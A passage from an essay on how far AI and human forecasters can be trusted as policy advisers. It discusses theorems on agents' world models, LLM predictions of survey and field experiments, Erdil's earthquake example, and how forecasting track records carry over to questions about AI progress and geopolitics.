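If δ is 10% and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when P is 50%. When P is 1%, the limit is 1.5 points, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible. Even a capable agent's estimates may therefore be least reliable for rare events, on which ministers most need advice. For agents that aim only at the very next state, even perfect performance reveals nothing definite about the probabilities.

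An event forecaster only answers questions, so it doesn't have to show the ability that this theorem requires, though an AI that manages long projects might. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment fully, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of full observation and covers agents that act partly at random, but the reconstruction is less accurate. An economy still differs greatly from both settings, because people change their behavior when the policy changes.

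### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can test how well people predict effects, rather than infer it from theorems, by asking them to predict randomised experiments, because the results are both events and effects.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) used an online experiment in which people pressed the A and B keys as quickly as they could, for various kinds of pay and encouragement. Pope had long worried about his own ability to forecast research results, he explains in Chicago Booth's *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better*. The two economists contacted 314 academic experts, and 208 predicted the effort under all 15 treatments, according to their VoxEU column. The experts first saw how hard people worked at three benchmark rates of pay, which gave them an idea of how much incentives mattered.

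The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics who were more senior, more frequently cited, or had relevant experience were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts were better than students and other non-experts at predicting how much effort each treatment would produce, but no better at ranking the treatments. A manager who only wanted to pick the most effective treatment would therefore have gained little by asking an expert instead of a student.

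Language models soon did about as well as groups of people. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated a study of GPT-4, now an old model. *Nature* published the study in 2026. They used the model to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had involved almost 120,000 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones, even in studies that appeared after the model's training data ended, whose results it could not have memorized. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

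The model was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Suppose a letter costs $10 to send and each vaccination is worth $300. If the model predicts that the letter will raise the chance of vaccination by 4 percentage points, the letter appears to be worth $12, and the health service should send it. But if the true increase is 2 points, the letter is worth only $6, which is less than it costs. A model with GPT-4's bias could therefore pick the best of several letters and still recommend one that cost more than it was worth. Users can correct a known bias by halving the estimates, but only for experiments similar to those in which researchers measured it. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

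Field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary lives, are closer to policy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 such experiments from leading economics publications. Some of the results may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate that figure. Accuracy also varied widely between experiments, and the models had particular difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are common in political decisions.

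Training on past experiments can make a language model better at predicting how people respond to new situations, which counts in favour of AI advisers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had never seen, their best model's predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before the training. But the model improved by learning from experiments, not from a record of forecasting elections.

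Other tests have gone less well. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. A minister who consulted them about petrol rationing might wrongly conclude that a whole group of voters opposed it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing people with simulations is unreliable, and mainly studies ways of using the models' predictions alongside real data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a dispute over whether such models can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, with critics questioning what the models are predicting.

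Even a model that predicted every survey experiment correctly would have shown only part of what the minister needs. In these experiments, people typically read some text and answer a question minutes later, and one participant's answer doesn't affect the others. By contrast, when a government releases its oil reserves, traders respond to the release, other governments respond to the traders, and drivers respond to the price for months. A survey experiment could measure how a message changes support for rationing, but not whether rationing would cause queues.

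### Earthquakes and the number of questions

Ege Erdil's *Forecasts are not enough* explains how someone could forecast well while knowing almost nothing about effects. To predict the next earthquake above magnitude 8 in Chile, Erdil would count those in the past 100 years. If there had been ten, he would put the chance at about 10% a year. A geologist who understood tectonic plates in detail but didn't know the dates of past earthquakes would make much worse forecasts. Erdil would therefore be the better adviser to someone selling earthquake insurance, but the geologist would be more useful to someone who wanted to make earthquakes less frequent.

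His explanation is that understanding is usually local. A scientist may know exactly how a few parts of a system affect each other, but real events depend on all the other parts too. Newton's laws describe a block sliding down a slope very well, but they are almost useless for predicting what a camera pointed out of the window will record. An economist may understand how interest rates affect inflation and still forecast inflation badly, because oil shortages and spending bills also affect it. A simple statistical model fitted to past inflation may forecast it better.

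If people can understand a subject well and still forecast poorly, a forecasting contest may rank the better adviser below the worse one, which also bears on the fourth premise. This possibility also weakens some of the evidence against economists. Their inflation forecasts can fail because of events unrelated to the effect they were asked about, so the tests that supplied the actual energy prices are more informative than ordinary forecast errors.

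Erdil concludes that the more someone wants to intervene, the more important understanding becomes. Traders mostly take prices as given, so forecasts serve them well. Their own trades do affect prices, however, and trading firms study that effect in much more detail.

Erdil thinks that replacing the geologist or the economist with conditional forecasts, one for each possible action, would take too many forecasts. A minister with ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to ration petrol and whether to cut fuel tax, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. A person who understands the system can summarise their effects with fewer numbers. If each measure changes the price by a fixed amount whatever the others are, 11 numbers are enough, one for the price with no measures and one for each measure's effect. If every pair of measures can also interact, the total rises to 56. The minister can also see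 from these numbers which measure matters most, but would have to work that out from a list of 1,024 forecasts.

AI has weakened this argument. When forecasts came from paid experts or prediction markets, asking 1,024 questions was impractical. Alexander points out that extra questions are cheap for an AI. At $8 a forecast, the full list would cost about $8,200, which is trivial for a national energy policy. With 20 choices, there would be more than a million policies, and forecasting them all would cost over $8 million, but an AI could forecast a sample and fit a simple model to the answers.

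One commenter on Erdil's essay argues that the number of questions was never the main difficulty, because even when an important decision has only a few options, as in an election, the forecasts can reflect correlation rather than causation. That seems right, and being able to make many forecasts easily doesn't solve the problem, because they can all have the same flaw. The commenter also points out that a single randomised trial can replace many forecasts made to rule out confounders.

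In reply to another comment, Erdil expects that with a couple of hours of research he could make up most of an expert's advantage on a specific question. He doesn't think this undermines his argument, because setting up conditional prediction markets on every possible action for every decision would cost too much. But an AI forecaster can do such research in minutes, and unlike someone who only counts past earthquakes, it has probably read the geology textbooks. So there is no reason to assume that it lacks understanding. However, its score would look the same whether it had used the textbooks or only the dates of past earthquakes.

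### The options, the questions and the goals

A forecaster also relies on someone else to choose the questions. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions that policymakers care about. In the Hormuz crisis, a minister could have got an excellent forecast of crude oil prices and still missed the shortage of refining capacity that was pushing up petrol prices.

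Thinking of a new option can be worth more than improving any probability. In the stockpile example, the minister's best choice was to skip the $3 billion stockpile, at an expected cost of $0.8 billion, and a perfect forecast of the closure was worth nothing. Now suppose an official suggests paying distant suppliers $0.3 billion for the right to emergency deliveries, which would prevent the loss just as well. The expected cost falls to $0.3 billion without any new information about the strait. A perfect forecast also becomes useful, because the minister can then buy the contract only when a closure is coming, which lowers the expected cost further, to $0.12 billion.

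Language models can also suggest options and then forecast the results of each. A system that did both would be much closer to an adviser than one that only answers the questions it is given. But forecasting contests don't score suggestions, so ranking high in one is no evidence that the system would have suggested the contract.

Choosing goals is harder to delegate to a forecaster. A forecaster could predict whether voters will approve of the minister's decision five years from now, since a poll result is an event. But a poll can't settle whether the minister ought to do what voters will later approve of or protect a minority whom they will have forgotten. Juliette Kayyem, a former American homeland security official on the same panel, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next. She measures success in a disaster by the harm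 avoided, such as 4,000 deaths where there might have been 100,000. The harm avoided is an effect, measured against 100,000 deaths that nobody will ever observe.

### How far a track record extends

A good record of forecasting some events may not even carry over to forecasting others. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the one about the equations of fluid flow.

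One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. A good overall record can hide a weakness like this. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 5% chance. Of the 980 unrelated to AI, 39 happen. Of the 20 about AI progress, ten happen. In total, 49 events happen, or 4.9%, so the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated even though the AI events happened ten times as often as forecast.

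Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The specialists' advantage doesn't seem to extend to politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a set of predictions that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up. He correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, for example, and was close on the size of the largest training runs. Most of his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. Nardo points out that extending a trend on a graph works well for computing power, but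 that many such methods don't apply to political change.

So anyone who wants to rely on a record has to ask which questions it contains.

| Question | Evidence that would justify trust |
|---|---|
| Who will win an election, or how many cars a company will sell this quarter | The ordinary contest record |
| How fast AI will improve | A record on AI progress |
| What society will be like in several decades | Very little is available, so the reasons matter more than the score |
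| Which message will persuade more people | Predictions of unpublished experiments of the same kind |
| What a release of oil reserves would do to prices | Trials or past releases where possible, and a causal explanation that others can check |
| Which options to consider | The quality of earlier suggestions |
| Which results to prefer | No forecasting record |

Some questions fall into more than one row. In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. As he explains in Astral Codex Ten, the movement he belongs to had recently committed much of its money and energy to such a treaty. He decided not to defer to the forecasts, because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate, and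 because AI specialists had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He admits that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

He was only partly right to do so. A treaty between two governments is a geopolitical event, and superforecasters have their best record in geopolitics, while AI specialists seem to have a poor one. His better reason, which does justify an adjustment, is that a treaty may depend on how alarming AI becomes, and forecasters have tended to underestimate this. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI advances much faster than the systems expect, and that the chance of a treaty is 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a treaty is then about 3%, which is higher than either forecast but still low.

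A low chance of a treaty isn't enough to decide whether the movement should change its plans. The forecasts presumably took its campaign into account, so a donor would need to know the chance without the campaign, as with the project on colds. If that chance is 0.5%, the campaign has made a treaty six times as likely, and a donor who thinks a treaty would prevent a catastrophe could accept the forecast and still donate.
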